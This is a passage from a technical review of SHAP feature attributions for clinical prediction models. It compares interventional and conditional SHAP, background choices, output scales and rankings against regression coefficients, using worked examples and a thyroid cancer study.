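### The dispute over which is right

Lundberg and Lee helped start the dispute by defining SHAP with the conditional version but computing it as though the predictors were independent, which gives the interventional version. Aas and colleagues treated this as an error and developed ways to estimate the conditional version. In a simulation using a linear model with three normally distributed predictors, the original method was less accurate than all of their alternatives once the correlations exceeded 0.05. But they measured accuracy by the distance from the conditional Shapley values, so the simulation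 shows that assuming independence approximates conditional SHAP poorly and gives no reason to prefer conditional SHAP.

Some ways of computing SHAP values can combine predictor values that no real patient could have, such as values that imply a height of two and a half metres. The model has learned nothing about such people, and *shapr* argues that its output for them has little practical relevance. How much this matters depends on the model. A regression without interactions adds up its terms separately, so an impossible combination does no particular harm on the log-odds scale. A forest or a neural network, the kinds of model for which people most need SHAP, may produce almost any output for such a combination.

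Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the supposed error was correct. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Weight and BMI are connected in the body, but anyone can change one number in the model's input and leave the other alone, and these numbers are the only causes of the output. To find out what one input does, an analyst should therefore fix it and let the others vary as they normally would, without adjusting them to match. This gives the interventional version of SHAP, which requires no knowledge of what causes what in the patient. They use an example like f = x1, with two perfectly correlated yes/no inputs, to show that conditional SHAP can credit an input on which the output doesn't depend.

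Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a LASSO to records of 442 people with diabetes to predict disease progression over a year. Seven of the ten predictors had coefficients of zero, but conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero values. They also found that if a patient's exact age, BMI and laboratory values each occur nowhere else in the data, fixing any one of them leaves a group consisting of that patient alone, and every predictor gets the same SHAP value. Analysts avoid this by smoothing or by assuming a distribution, but different methods give somewhat different values.

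In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional and conditional SHAP suit different tasks. They used a US national health survey of 25,535 people to build a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. Interventional SHAP gave BMI zero importance. Conditional SHAP gave it some importance, and gave the other variables less than interventional SHAP did, because BMI carries information about waist circumference and the other predictors. Conditional SHAP could therefore help someone check whether a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers deliberately left out, such as ethnicity.

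Their first experiment favours the interventional version and their second the conditional. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's predictors by SHAP value, and set them to their average values one after another in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the interventional value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when a predictor is set to its average. In the second experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a LASSO, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it gave some credit to correlated genes that the LASSO had dropped. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads weight across more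 genes, also improved the interventional ranking.

Interventional SHAP seems better suited to a clinician who wants to know how a risk calculator reached its output. It is also the natural version to compare with a regression coefficient, because a predictor with a coefficient of zero has an interventional SHAP value of zero. Conditional SHAP is more useful to a researcher who is more interested in the information the predictors carry than in the model itself. Conditional SHAP values still describe associations, so the 0.45 for x2 in the f = x1 example is not evidence that x2 affects health.

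Authors still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional one. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper used, and "we used SHAP" does not specify it.

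### Compared with whom

Every SHAP value depends on the background, the set of patients who supply the average prediction and the values for withheld predictors. If the background is all surgical patients, the 82-year-old woman's age and the urgency of her operation both raise her predicted risk. If it is other 82-year-olds having urgent operations, both contribute exactly zero under interventional SHAP, because replacing her age and urgency with theirs changes nothing. Both answers are correct, but a surgeon who already knows her age and the urgency of her operation might prefer the second.

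In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues varied the background for a neural network that predicts death in hospital from 21 measurements in intensive-care patients. They compared a background in which 8.8% of patients had died, as in the full data, with one in which half had. The ranking of predictors changed, although those at the top and bottom stayed much the same. Balancing also removed several points that looked like errors from the plots. They recommend it partly because models built from the top predictors then generally had a higher AUC, although they had also balanced the patients being explained.

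But a balanced background compares each patient with an artificial group in which death is as common as survival. If a patient's predicted risk lies between the average predictions for the two backgrounds, their SHAP values would add up to a positive number with the original background and a negative number with the balanced one. That may be fine for choosing predictors, but it would be confusing for clinicians interpreting a patient's risk.

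SHAP values also vary by chance, because software often uses a small random sample as the background. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of how to explain radiotherapy risks to people with breast cancer, repeated SHAP with different backgrounds of 30 cases. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.59, and the top-ten lists from two runs typically shared about six predictors. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside monitoring system, agreement between top-five lists rose from 0.78 with 25 background cases to 0.87 with 100, on a scale where 1 means the same five predictors. Larger samples brought little or no further gain. With an event rate of 4.4%, even a sample of 100 would contain only about four or five cases with the event.

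SHAP tutorials commonly use 100 background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested that size on four datasets, one of them on diabetes. For one refused loan, two runs on the same model and applicant produced top-three lists with no predictor in common. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was very confident. On the larger datasets, redrawing the background cases changed the explanation more than retraining the model did. Anyone who compares a SHAP ranking with a list of coefficients should therefore first check how much the SHAP ranking changes between runs.

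### Log-odds or probability

SHAP can divide up either the log-odds or the probability that a logistic regression predicts. In the SORT example, urgency adds 1.657 to the log-odds whatever order the predictors are added in, so averaging over the orders matters only on the probability scale.

A SHAP value can even differ in direction between the log-odds and probability scales. Suppose a model has a single predictor, a severity score, which divides patients into three equally large groups with log-odds of −5, −3 and −1. A patient in the middle group has the average log-odds, so the score's SHAP value is zero on that scale. The three groups' risks are 0.7%, 4.7% and 26.9%, with an average of 10.8%, so the same patient's SHAP value on the probability scale is −6 percentage points. It is negative because the high-risk group pulls the average risk above that of the middle group.

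In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) analyse the general case of a regression with two independent predictors, where interventional and conditional SHAP are identical, so the choice between them cannot cause any disagreement. They find that a predictor's SHAP value can have a different sign depending on whether the output is the log-odds, the probability or the final yes-or-no decision, and that each output can rank a different predictor first. These disagreements also appear in the ranking for a whole cohort, because a given change in log-odds moves the probability most when the risk is near 50%, so the probability scale gives more weight to predictors that vary among high-risk patients. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a model whose most important predictors are ordered differently on the log-odds and probability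 scales.

Aas and colleagues consider the choice of scale a practical question. Probabilities are easier to understand, but some of a patient's SHAP values can add up to an impossible probability, below 0 or above 1. Log-odds avoid this problem but mean little to most people.

Clinical papers report SHAP values in both probabilities and log-odds. Padmanabhan and colleagues used probabilities to explain their forest model of heart disease, which is usual for forests because their trees produce proportions. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) used log-odds for boosted trees. Regression coefficients are always on the log-odds scale, so a study that compares them with a forest's SHAP values is usually comparing different scales as well as different measures and models.

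### Linear, Tree and Kernel SHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with every additional predictor. The six predictors in the septic shock study form 64 coalitions, and 20 predictors would form more than a million. Software therefore relies on shortcuts, which differ in what they compute as well as in speed.

Linear SHAP is the simplest method. If the model is linear and the analyst treats the predictors as independent, the SHAP values can be calculated directly from the coefficients and the predictors' averages, without evaluating coalitions of predictors.

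Kernel SHAP works with any model. It takes a sample of coalitions, computes v for each, and fits a weighted regression with one row per coalition and one column per predictor, each marking whether the predictor is present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights, the coefficients of this regression are the Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With six predictors, a coalition of one gets six times the weight of a coalition of three. When there are too many coalitions to include all of them, the result is an estimate that varies somewhat from run to run. The original version fills in withheld predictors independently, so it is interventional.

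Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute SHAP values quickly, without sampling coalitions, which has made it popular for forests and boosted trees. Its interventional form uses a background sample, as described above, but its path-dependent form does not need one. When the path-dependent form reaches a split on a withheld predictor, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training patients who went each way. This captures correlation between predictors only to the extent that the tree's splits reflect it. Aas and colleagues tested an early version of Tree SHAP and found it potentially very inaccurate as an estimate of conditional SHAP. Two papers that cite Tree SHAP can therefore report different quantities, especially if they used software versions released several years apart.

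### From one patient to a ranking

The usual ranking for a cohort of N patients is based on mean absolute SHAP:

mean absolute SHAP of predictor j = (1/N) × Σ_i |φ_j for patient i|

Researchers drop the minus signs before averaging SHAP values across patients because the positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out to roughly zero. The resulting average doesn't show whether a predictor raises or lowers the risk, so studies often add a plot with one dot per patient to show this.

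The ranking depends on all the earlier choices. In the f = x1 example with a correlation of 0.9, interventional SHAP gives x1 and x2 mean absolute values of 0.80 and 0. Conditional SHAP gives them 0.50 and 0.36, so x2 would appear in the chart as a close second even though the formula doesn't use it.

Averaging also makes rare conditions look unimportant. For the hypothetical clotting disorder with a coefficient of 2.0, the one patient in 200 who has it gets a SHAP value of 1.99 in log-odds, and the other 199 each get −0.01. The mean absolute value is 0.02, a twelfth of the 0.24 for smoking. Nohara and colleagues propose using the variance of the SHAP values instead, which gives more weight to large values. The square root of that variance is the standard deviation calculated earlier from the coefficients, which was 0.14 for the disorder and 0.24 for smoking, a much smaller difference.

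Closely related predictors can also rank low individually because they share their importance. Nohara and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1,534 stroke patients to predict who would leave hospital with a significant disability. Ten of the predictors were scores for everyday activities, such as eating or walking, and none stood out much. SHAP values can be added together, so the researchers combined the ten predictors' values for each patient without refitting the model. The combined group ranked second and was about as important as the leading predictor, a standard scale of stroke severity. A reader of the original ranking could easily have concluded that everyday abilities hardly mattered to the model.

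The number of patients in the average is a smaller concern. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared rankings from 50, 100 and 300 cases with a reference ranking from up to 600, and found that 50 were enough for close agreement on most of its datasets. But averaging over more patients doesn't remove errors from an unlucky background sample if the same sample is used for all of them.

The choice of patients to average over can matter more. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used the records of 245,614 Scottish patients over 50 to predict falls. They computed SHAP values separately for 6,928 low-risk and 2,362 high-risk patients because they were concerned that an average over everyone would hide risk factors that matter only in some groups. Then they split the low-risk group at age 65. For some predictors, including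 antipsychotic drugs and a previous stroke, the contributions in the younger and older patients tended to point in opposite directions. A single bar in a chart of mean absolute values would have shown only that these predictors mattered to some extent.

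## Coefficients and SHAP values computed on the same regression

In a logistic regression, a predictor's interventional SHAP value on the log-odds scale is its coefficient multiplied by the patient's value minus the average value. Coefficients and SHAP values can still rank the same model's predictors differently, because the two rankings use different measures of how much a predictor varies among patients.

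### From a coefficient to a SHAP value

Write the regression's output for one patient as

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_M x_M

Interventional SHAP fills in the withheld predictors from background patients. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each withheld predictor contributes its coefficient times its mean, m_j:

v(S) = b₀ + Σ_{j in S} b_j x_j + Σ_{j not in S} b_j m_j

When predictor j joins the coalition, b_j m_j becomes b_j x_j and nothing else changes. The predictor therefore adds b_j(x_j − m_j) whether it arrives first, last or in between. Shapley's formula averages these identical contributions, which gives

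φ_j = b_j (x_j − m_j)

Lundberg and Lee call this result Linear SHAP and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noticing it earlier. They give the intercept b₀ as the baseline, which is correct only if every predictor has a mean of zero. In general, the baseline is the average log-odds, b₀ + Σ b_j m_j. Aas and colleagues prove the same formula for conditional SHAP when the predictors are independent. The derivation above does not use correlations between predictors, so the formula holds for interventional SHAP however strongly they are related.

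In SORT, urgent surgery adds 1.657 to the 82-year-old woman's log-odds. If 30% of the background patients had urgent operations and the rest had planned ones, her SHAP value for urgency is 1.657 × 0.7 = 1.16, and a patient with a planned operation gets 1.657 × (−0.3) = −0.50. The printed equation adds nothing for a planned operation, while a SHAP chart shows it lowering the risk. Both describe the same formula, but the equation compares patients with someone having planned surgery, and SHAP compares them with the average background patient.

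No patient can have the average value of a yes/no predictor. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of an average gender that is half female and half male. On the log-odds scale this does not affect the result, because comparing the woman with the average gives the same answer as comparing her with each background patient and averaging the differences. The difference is 1.657 for 70% of them and zero for the other 30%, which again averages to 1.16.

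Nohara and colleagues point out that, for such a model, plotting a predictor's SHAP values against its measured values gives a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. A reader can therefore recover the coefficient from the SHAP values of two patients with different measured values. Calculating SHAP values from patients' measurements requires only the coefficients and the means, so SHAP saves the reader some arithmetic but adds no information about how the regression works.

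The same reasoning applies to models that transform each predictor separately before adding them up. *A Machine Learning Model for Post-Concussion Musculoskeletal Injury Risk in Collegiate Athletes* replaces each predictor's value with its "weight of evidence", a score for how strongly the range containing that value is associated with the outcome. The SHAP value is then the coefficient times the difference between the athlete's score and the average score. The formula fails for a product of two predictors, such as the age and diabetes term in PREVENT, unless the analyst treats the product as a separate predictor.

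It also fails on the probability scale. Kumar and Chandran show why for two independent, normally distributed predictors. Learning the value of one predictor shifts the patient's expected log-odds and narrows the range of log-odds the patient might have. Only the shift matters on the log-odds scale, but both changes affect the average probability because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nonlinear.

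Some researchers use a general-purpose SHAP algorithm on a regression, rather than the exact linear formula, so that they can treat all their models alike. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* applied Kernel SHAP to its best model, a logistic regression, using 50 cluster centres to represent the background patients. It then repeated the ranking with the exact formula. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.982 and the same top five predictors, so approximation error made little difference there.

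### Two ways to measure spread

To rank predictors for a cohort, an analyst averages the absolute SHAP values. The coefficient is the same for every patient, so it comes out of the average:

mean absolute SHAP = |b| × mean absolute deviation

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of patients from the mean. The size of a standardised coefficient has almost the same form:

standardised coefficient = |b| × standard deviation

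The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so patients far from the mean count for more. It is never smaller than the mean absolute deviation. The rankings would be identical if the ratio of the two were the same for every predictor, but the ratio depends on the shape of each predictor's distribution.

For a normally distributed predictor, the ratio of the mean absolute deviation to the standard deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80. For a yes/no predictor with prevalence p, the patients who have the characteristic are 1 − p away from the mean, and the rest are p away. The mean absolute deviation is then 2p(1−p) and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the ratio is 2√(p(1−p)).

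| Predictor | Mean absolute deviation ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, prevalence 50% | 1.00 |
| Yes/no, prevalence 20% or 80% | 0.80 |
| Normally distributed | 0.80 |
| Yes/no, prevalence 10% | 0.60 |
| Strongly skewed laboratory value (log-normal, SD of the logarithm 1) | 0.58 |
| Yes/no, prevalence 4% | 0.39 |
| Yes/no, prevalence 1% | 0.20 |

Switching from standardised coefficients to mean absolute SHAP moves a finding with a prevalence between 20% and 80% up relative to a normally distributed predictor such as age, and moves a rarer finding down. A finding present in 1% of patients needs a standardised coefficient four times as large as that of age to match it in the SHAP ranking. Skewed laboratory values also move down, but by less.

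The gap comes from how the SHAP values are averaged, and it disappears if the analyst squares them first. Nohara and colleagues prove that their variance-based ranking, applied to a regression, exactly matches the ranking by standardised coefficients. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes mean absolute and mean squared SHAP as the two most common summaries for a whole model. A researcher who ranks predictors by mean squared SHAP in a regression on the log-odds scale is therefore ranking them by standardised coefficients, perhaps without realising it.

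### One model, three rankings

Suppose a regression has three predictors. Age is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years and has a coefficient of 0.05 per year. A previous event, such as an earlier clot, has a coefficient of 1.5, and 4% of patients have had one. A common finding has a coefficient of 0.4 and occurs in half of patients.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standardised coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP |
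|---|---|---|---|
| Age (per year) | 0.05 (3rd) | 0.50 (1st) | 0.40 (1st) |
| Previous event | 1.50 (1st) | 0.29 (2nd) | 0.12 (3rd) |
| Common finding | 0.40 (2nd) | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.20 (2nd) |

The three columns rank the predictors in three different orders, but all three are correct and describe the same equation and the same patients. Age ranks last among the raw coefficients only because its unit is a single year. The other two columns differ only in how they order the previous event and the common finding, because the ratio is 0.39 at a prevalence of 4%.

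For a patient who has had the event, its SHAP value is 1.5 × 0.96 = 1.44. Age contributes as much only in patients at least 29 years older or younger than average, and the common finding never contributes more than 0.20 in either direction. The event is therefore usually the most important predictor for patients who have had it, even though it ranks last by SHAP. For the other 96% of patients, its SHAP value is −0.06. These small negative values make up half of its score in the ranking, because deviations above and below a mean always balance.

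As with diabetes in PREVENT, a different mix of patients can change the ranking. If 20% of patients had a previous event, that predictor would have a standardised coefficient of 0.60 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.48, and would rank first on all three measures. Reported agreement between the two explanations of a regression may therefore show only that no important predictor was rare.

The *beeswarm plot* page of the SHAP documentation explains that the default order favours broad average impact over rare but large effects, and that users who want to find the large ones can sort by the maximum absolute value instead. But a single patient can then determine the ranking. In the example, the maximum for the previous event is 1.44, while the maximum for age depends on the oldest or youngest patient in the dataset, so one 90-year-old in a cohort with an average age of 60 would be enough to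 put age first.

Rare but large effects also occur in real data. In the mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), blood protein has low overall importance but is among the most important predictors for some individuals. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* also reports such a predictor, in a logistic regression on intensive-care data. Creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, ranked only 14th of 21 predictors by SHAP value, yet very high levels strongly affected the prediction. A doctor who used the ranking to decide which results to check would give creatinine low priority, even for patients in kidney failure.

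### What SHAP inherits from the coefficients

The creatinine example used SHAP because the predictors were hard to rank from the regression itself. Two-thirds had p-values below 0.001, and several were strongly correlated. SHAP gave a clear order, but each bar in the SHAP chart is a coefficient multiplied by a measure of spread, so if collinearity has made the coefficient unstable, the bar is just as unstable.

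In sample A, the two blood pressure readings with a correlation of 0.95 had coefficients of 0.55 and −0.12, which give mean absolute SHAP values of 0.44 and 0.10. In sample B, the coefficients were −0.10 and 0.46, and the SHAP values are 0.08 and 0.37. The first reading has the larger SHAP value in sample A and the second has the larger one in sample B, the same reversal as in the table of coefficients. For a patient in sample A with two equally high readings, the SHAP values would also show one reading raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it.

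Adding the two readings' SHAP values for each patient before averaging gives 0.35 in sample A and 0.29 in sample B. These are much closer, for the same reason that the sum of the coefficients was stable.

Adding SHAP values also solves the problem of reference categories. In Gelman's model of rodents in New York apartments, assuming for simplicity that each of the four ethnic groups makes up a quarter of the residents, the "Hispanic" column has a SHAP value for a Hispanic household of 0.80 if white residents are the reference and 0.11 if Black residents are. The other columns make up the difference, because the household's zero in each of them also differs from that column's average. The household's SHAP values for all the ethnicity columns add up to 0.48 whichever group is the reference. Adding also works for age and its square. The values have to be added before taking absolute values,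 though, and a default SHAP chart shows the columns separately.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* shows how uncertain the lower part of such a ranking can be. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with 20 terms to data on middle-aged and older people, computed SHAP values, and repeated the process on resampled data to see how far each rank moved. Age came first every time. The 95% intervals ran from 2nd to 7th place for sex and from 2nd to 6th for height. Cholesterol, diastolic pressure and several other predictors had intervals spanning ten or more places.

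Body mass mattered more to the model than BMI's rank of 12th (interval 8th to 20th) suggests, since body weight ranked 4th and the product of BMI and age ranked 5th. Together, the body measurements had a mean absolute SHAP of 0.272, not far below the 0.317 for the demographic variables. Rankings from 50 versions of the model agreed very closely overall, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical orders, though variables near the bottom can still move a good deal when overall agreement is this high.

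### Thyroid nodules and the two gaps

Doctors at a hospital near Cádiz developed a logistic regression that estimates how likely a thyroid nodule, a lump in the gland at the base of the neck, is to be cancerous. *External Validation of a Predictive Model for Thyroid Cancer Risk* (Fernández Alba, Carral and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's coefficients and the characteristics of 455 patients who had thyroid surgery, which are unusually complete data for comparing coefficients with SHAP values. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those figures using the formulas above.

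| Predictor | Prevalence | Coefficient | Standardised coefficient | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid nodule | 77% | 1.98 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Dark on ultrasound (hypoechoic) | 35% | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Microcalcifications | 11% | 1.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Irregular margins | 11% | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Suspicious lymph nodes | 7% | 1.05 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Autoimmune thyroiditis | 20% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
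| Male sex | 20% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that often accompany thyroid cancer, rank above autoimmune thyroiditis by standardised coefficient and below it by mean absolute SHAP. Solid and hypoechoic nodules also change places. The two orders are still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across all ten yes/no predictors for which the paper gives a prevalence. Both rankings use the same model and patients, so the differences between them come only from the choice of measure.

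In a newer study from the same hospital, *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk*, Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026) also compared regression with other types of model. They used the records of 861 patients who had thyroid surgery between 2010 and 2023. They trained the models on the 432 patients seen before 2019, of whom 94 had cancer, and tested them on the 429 seen later, of whom 92 had cancer. They kept the earlier regression's predictors but re-estimated its coefficients. The random forest, XGBoost, a set of pooled decision trees and a neural network used the same columns of data.

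In the later patients, the regression had an AUC of 0.838, the forest 0.843 and XGBoost 0.844, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The pooled trees had an AUC of 0.821 and the neural network 0.768. Because the three best models predicted about equally well from the same information, this comparison avoids the septic shock study's problem of a weaker model.

Fernández Alba and colleagues ranked the regression's predictors by standardised coefficient, and those of the forest and XGBoost by mean absolute SHAP value on the later patients. They also computed SHAP values for the regression, a step many papers leave out, which lets readers examine the two gaps separately.

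| Comparison | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficients vs regression SHAP | Measure | 0.85 |
| Regression SHAP vs XGBoost SHAP | Model | 0.88 |
| Regression SHAP vs forest SHAP | Model | 0.69 |
| Regression coefficients vs XGBoost SHAP | Both | 0.77 |
| Regression coefficients vs forest SHAP | Both | 0.71 |

For XGBoost, the correlation is 0.85 when only the measure changes, 0.88 when only the model changes, and 0.77 when both change, so the two gaps add up. For the forest they partly cancel, and the correlation is slightly higher when both change (0.71) than when only the model changes (0.69). With SHAP values for both models in each comparison, XGBoost looks a good deal closer to the regression than the forest does (0.88 versus 0.69). A paper that reported only the last two rows would have made the two models look about equally close to it (0.77 versus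 0.71).

The 0.85 is not evidence that either explanation is right, because anyone with the coefficients and the patients' characteristics could have calculated it without SHAP software. The two rankings probably differ partly because they describe different patients, since researchers usually standardise coefficients with the spreads in the training data. Microcalcifications were present in 19.0% of the earlier patients and 10.5% of the later ones. High levels of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, were present in 17 of the earlier patients and only one of the later ones, so any SHAP ranking based on the later group will almost inevitably put high TSH near the bottom, however large its coefficient.

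The forest's 0.69 needs similar caution, because SHAP values are usually in probabilities for a forest but in log-odds for XGBoost. In *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, the leading predictor, how far patients could open their mouths before treatment, had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.127 in a forest and 1.254 in XGBoost. The researchers attributed this tenfold difference to the output scale and compared only ranks and directions. Ranking removes the difference in units but not the extra weight on high-risk patients. If the thyroid study used the usual settings, some of the gap that seems to come from using a forest could therefore come from the scale.

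Agreement on the paper's six leading predictors looks much better than the correlations suggest. The coefficients and the forest's SHAP values rank the same six first, in the same order: microcalcifications, hypoechogenicity, age, low TSH, irregular margins and suspicious lymph nodes. XGBoost only swaps the fourth and fifth. The published p-values fit a comparison of 14 terms, with age and its square counted separately. If six of the 14 match perfectly and the forest's overall correlation is only 0.71, all the disagreement must be among the other eight. The rank correlation for those eight is about −0.57, which is closer to a reversed order than to agreement. The same calculation for XGBoost gives −0.22.

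A more mundane explanation is that the published list, which has a single line for age, may hide a disagreement over the squared term. In the 2025 version of the model, the coefficient is −0.18 per year for age and 0.001 for age squared. Patients' ages had a standard deviation of roughly 13 years, so age on its own would have a standardised coefficient of about −2.4, nearly three times the size of any in the table above, and the squared term would offset much of it. Ranking the two terms separately makes little sense for a regression and even less for a forest, which can get the same split from either column.

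With only 14 terms, none of these correlations is precise. Even under the generous assumption that the terms are a random sample of possible predictors, the 95% interval around 0.85 runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.95, and the interval around the forest's 0.69 runs from about 0.25 to 0.89. These intervals are too wide to show whether the measure gap or the model gap is usually larger. The regression's coefficients are also uncertain because the training data had only about seven cancers per term, which Fernández Alba and colleagues acknowledge is below the recommended minimum.

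They suggest that the similar rankings help explain the equal AUCs, since the tree models captured little from these predictors that the regression had missed. Their better evidence is that adding flexible curves and interactions to the regression did not improve it. Despite their similar rankings, the models are not interchangeable for a surgeon. At the group's prespecified 9.55% risk threshold, the regression would have flagged 214 of the 429 later patients as high-risk and identified 79 of the 92 cancers. XGBoost, whose SHAP ranking was the closest to the regression's, would have flagged 301 patients and identified 91 cancers.

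## Why a more complex model can rank predictors differently

A complex model can rank predictors differently from a regression because it has captured a pattern that a sum of straight-line effects cannot represent. The rankings can also differ arbitrarily, when several ways of using the predictors give equally good predictions and training produces one of them. Patterns the regression missed probably explain little of the difference in the thyroid study, where adding flexible curves and interactions did not improve the regression. In other datasets, such patterns can move a predictor from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

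The worked examples below use interventional SHAP on the log-odds scale for both models, so any difference between the rankings is a model gap.

### Risk that rises at both ends

Body temperature is dangerous when it is very high or very low. Let x be a patient's temperature minus the safest temperature, in standard deviations. Suppose x is normally distributed around zero and the log-odds of death are x² plus a constant. The best straight line through this curve is flat, because its slope is the covariance of x and x², which equals the average of x³, and the cubes of the positive and negative values cancel out. The regression therefore gives temperature a coefficient of 0, so every patient's SHAP value for temperature in that model is also 0.

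A model that captures the curve gives each patient a SHAP value of x² − 1, because the average of x² is 1. The SHAP value is −1 for a patient at the safest temperature and +3 for a patient two standard deviations away in either direction. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.97. A predictor with a straight-line effect would need a standardised coefficient of about 1.2 to rank as high.

The size of this gap depends on which patients are in the dataset. On a ward of patients with infections, the average temperature might be one standard deviation above the safest value. The regression's coefficient would then be 2, and temperature would have a mean absolute SHAP of 1.60 in the regression and 1.79 in the curved model. The two rankings would look similar, but the regression would predict the lowest risk for the coldest patients.

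A curved relationship between one predictor and the outcome can also make a regression rank irrelevant predictors higher. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports a simulation that used real people's measurements from an American health survey, with an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As the effect of body mass index became more curved, a LASSO regression put more of its coefficient weight on irrelevant predictors. Presumably some of these were more common among very thin or very heavy people, so the regression could use them to approximate the curve. When the curve was slight, the regression still predicted better than boosted trees.

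### When one predictor changes the effect of another

Suppose the log-odds are x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal predictors. A rise in x1 increases the risk when x2 is positive and reduces it when x2 is negative. These effects cancel out across the cohort, so a regression without an interaction term gives both predictors a coefficient of 0.

For a model that captures the product, knowing only x1 does not change the expected output, because x2 averages zero. The same holds for knowing only x2, because x1 also averages zero. SHAP therefore assigns the whole product to whichever predictor is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives each predictor half the product, and the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.32 for both.

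Clinical effects rarely cancel out so completely. A more realistic formula is x1 + x1·x2, in which x1 raises the risk on average and x2 strengthens or weakens that effect. A regression without an interaction term gives x1 a coefficient of 1 and x2 a coefficient of 0. In a model that captures the interaction, the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 is almost the same as in the regression (0.80), while that of x2 rises from 0 to 0.32. So the regression's ranking is most likely to omit a predictor that modifies another's effect.

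*Explainable AI for Trees* reports interactions between predictors in two models. In its mortality model, a systolic pressure of 180 added more to the predicted risk of younger people than to that of older people. In its kidney disease model, a high white cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea was also high.

A complex model can also find interactions that exist only by chance in its training data. Vaulet, Al-Memar and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient boosted trees with individual explanations*, used ultrasound scans from a London hospital to predict whether an early pregnancy would still be viable at 11 to 14 weeks. Their boosted trees learned from the data that a large gestational sac is a worse sign when no heartbeat is visible. Clinicians already knew this, and the researchers had added this interaction to their regression by hand. The trees also treated a large discrepancy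 between two estimates of the pregnancy's age as protective in younger women and harmful in older ones. Nobody had reported that before, and the researchers suspect it may be a quirk of their training data.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Doctors who don't order a test for lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, usually have a reason. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied 6,039 hospital stays in South Korea. In 217 of them, the patient deteriorated, meaning they had an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a cardiac arrest or died. Lactate was missing for 7% of the patients who deteriorated and over 80% of the others. These figures imply that about 15% or more of the tested patients deteriorated, compared with about 0.3% of the untested ones. Doctors' suspicions probably don't fully explain the difference, because about 64% of the stays were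 in obstetrics and gynaecology, where patients are younger and may seldom need the test.

Suppose that the lactate level made no difference among tested patients. A complete-case regression, which leaves out every patient with a missing value, would give lactate a coefficient of zero. Boosted trees could still use lactate to separate tested patients from untested ones. XGBoost does this automatically because, as *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* explains, it sends patients with a missing value down whichever branch makes each split work better. SHAP then attributes the effect to lactate, and a bar chart does not show whether the level or the absence of a test mattered. The cardiology model's users see the five highest-ranked predictors for each patient, and one of those could be a missing value.

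Comparisons between model types often involve different data because some models can use records with missing values and others need the gaps filled in. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, the boosted trees received the missing values as they were, while the linear models and neural networks received averages in their place. Some of the difference between such models comes from how the data were prepared.

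Missingness indicators, which record whether a value is missing, can considerably affect a model's predictions. Sim and colleagues trained one network on age and five vital signs, and a second that also had a yes/no entry for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results. The first had an AUC of 0.831 and the second 0.849. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, similar entries raised the AUC of a boosted-tree model from 0.797 to 0.822 and that of another type of model from 0.740 to 0.836. *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model* describes an XGBoost model that predicts which patients have bacteria in their blood. Missingness indicators made up 12% of its total mean absolute SHAP, compared with 6% for body mass index, the third most important predictor.

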